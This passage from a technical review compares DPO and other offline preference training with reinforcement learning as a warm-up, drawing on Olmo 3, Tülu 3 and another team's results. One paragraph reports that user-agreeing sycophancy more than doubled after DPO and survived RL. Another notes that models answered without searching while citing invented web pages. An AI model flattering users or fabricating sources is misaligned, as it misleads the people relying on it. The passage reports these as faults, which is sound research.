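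Preference losses are rarely the final training stage in the pipelines above. NVIDIA uses RLHF for the last stage of reinforcement learning in Nemotron 3 Nano and Super, and DeepSeek finishes with distillation. Preference losses more commonly serve as a warm-up, and that role needs a different test.

Suppose model A solves 60% of problems on every attempt and never solves the others, while model B has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. A is twice as accurate, but GRPO can't improve it, because all the responses to a given problem earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. With B, 94% of groups of eight responses contain both correct and incorrect answers, so reinforcement learning can teach B to answer correctly more often. Real models are less extreme, but preference training can push a model towards A by making its responses too uniform.

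The Thomson team checked for this with reward@k, the expected best reward among k responses to the same prompt. Reward@1 is the average reward, and larger values of k show whether the model can still produce good responses when sampled several times. On held-out tasks, the model scored higher after the two DPO stages than before them at every k tested, so DPO improved single answers without losing the variety that reinforcement learning needs. But reward@k only predicts how well reinforcement learning will go, and running reinforcement learning on the models from before and after DPO is a better test.

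The team also chose its data mixture with reinforcement learning in mind. It maximised the geometric mean of the task scores, which falls sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher arithmetic mean than three scores of 0.6 (0.63 against 0.60) but a lower geometric mean (0.43 against 0.60). Reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from when a model almost always fails at a task, so a model with balanced scores may be the better starting point.

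### Does the advantage survive reinforcement learning?

*Olmo 3* reports the more direct test. The team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model, starting once from the SFT model and once from the DPO model.

| Training | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
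| SFT and RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

The DPO model led the SFT model by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points after it, so it kept most of its lead. Reinforcement learning added an average of 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so the team's statement that it gives greater improvements after DPO is true only of the final score. These are single runs, and the difference between the two gains is small.

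The averages hide large differences between tasks. On AIME 2025, the gap between the two starting points shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8. On IFEval, the SFT model was ahead before reinforcement learning and finished ahead by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. On GPQA, the gap grew from 2.8 points to 7.5. The team used reinforcement learning to train directly on mathematics and instruction following, and found that the two starting points often end up close on such tasks. A loss that wins offline because it produces a model that is better at mathematics may therefore lose much of its lead after reinforcement learning with a checker.

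Tülu 3 reports a similar result on GSM8K. Runs that started from the SFT and DPO models reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. The stronger starting model usually did better on the test problems.

In one case, the order of two DPO models reversed after reinforcement learning. In about a fifth of the unfiltered Olmo preference pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the Instruct model, the team removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The model trained on the filtered pairs wrote shorter answers and did worse on benchmarks such as AIME and MATH than the model trained without length control. After reinforcement learning, it did better than that model, and its training was more stable.

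The team suspects that the limit on response length explains the reversal at 7B. Reinforcement learning allowed at most 8,000 tokens per response, so a model that already wrote long answers had less room to develop its reasoning. The reversal is good evidence that the best DPO checkpoint can be the wrong starting point for reinforcement learning. The two models were trained on different data with the same loss, but losses also differ in how much they lengthen answers, so a ranking of losses could reverse in the same way.

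Reinforcement learning can also undo the improvement that offline papers measure most often. The table shows the released Olmo models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by their accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 / 57.6 | 50.6 / 62.7 | 52.1 / 64.6 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 / 66.2 | 78.6 / 70.7 | 74.2 / 72.5 |
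| Think 32B, longer training | 69.1 / 66.2 | 78.6 / 70.7 | 69.1 / 78.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 / 7.2 | 43.3 / 20.4 | 40.9 / 32.5 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 / 8.2 | 69.7 / 23.3 | 59.8 / 57.9 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of the 32B Think model by 9.5 points. About half of that gain was gone after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and all of it was gone after 2,300. Mathematics performance kept improving throughout. The 7B Think model is an exception, and the Instruct models kept most of their gains. Still, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two losses on AlpacaEval 2 could easily disappear when later training moves the score by 5 or 10.

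Some unwanted effects of DPO last longer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B models simply agree with the user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of this behaviour than training on the delta-learning pairs alone. A team that compares only benchmark scores could therefore choose a dataset or a loss with a side effect that later training doesn't remove.

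These experiments compare DPO with no DPO, or one DPO dataset with another. To compare losses, a team would have to train two copies of the same SFT model on the same pairs, each with a different well-tuned loss, and then give both copies identical reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 would suit this test because the institute has released its data and reinforcement learning code.

### The case for offline methods

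The most obvious advantage of offline training is that it uses less compute, mostly because it doesn't have to generate responses. Reinforcement learning for the 32B Olmo Think model used 20 nodes to generate responses and only 8 to update the model. The 8 training nodes still spent about three quarters of their time waiting for data. In one typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125.

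With a fixed dataset, a team can generate the responses once and reuse them for every loss, beta and seed. With DPO, it can also reuse the reference model's probabilities, which don't change for a fixed response while the reference stays frozen. The Tülu 3 team computed them once and stored them, so it didn't need to keep a reference model in memory. A fixed dataset saves less when online training needs only a few new batches of responses. Lanchantin and colleagues got the full benefit of online training on mathematics while refreshing the sampler only every 100 steps.

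Offline training can also use better labels. A reinforcement learning run has to score every response during training, which rules out slow or expensive judges. The Thomson team could use an expensive judge for its preference pairs because it had to run the judge only once. It could also give a stronger model the experts' marking guide to use when writing chosen responses. When the criteria improve, the team can relabel the same examples.

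Preference pairs are especially useful when no reliable reward model exists. The Thomson team had no good automatic measure of research planning, so it preferred responses from a model that did consistently better on complete research tasks over those from a weaker model. These labels are crude, since the stronger model must sometimes produce the worse plan. This method did not work for factual accuracy because no model was the most accurate on every example, so the team scored each response with a factuality judge and discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.

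Some faults are easy to correct with a simple rule. The models sometimes answered a research question without searching, and a typical answer of this kind cited seven web pages that the model had invented. The team paired these answers with responses that began with a search. The rule reliably identifies the mistake, although it can't be used to judge which finished report would be better.

DPO is also simpler to implement, but the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that the merits of DPO relative to a pipeline with a separate reward model depend on how expressive the models are, how much data is available and how well the assumptions about preferences hold.

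More offline data doesn't always help. In the Olmo experiments, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic benchmark improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or declined, while mathematics scores were still improving at that point. The team therefore tuned the dataset size. The Thomson team set aside a separate set of its recorded research steps for reinforcement learning, so that the model could first learn from expensive labels and then train on its own responses to the same kinds of decision.
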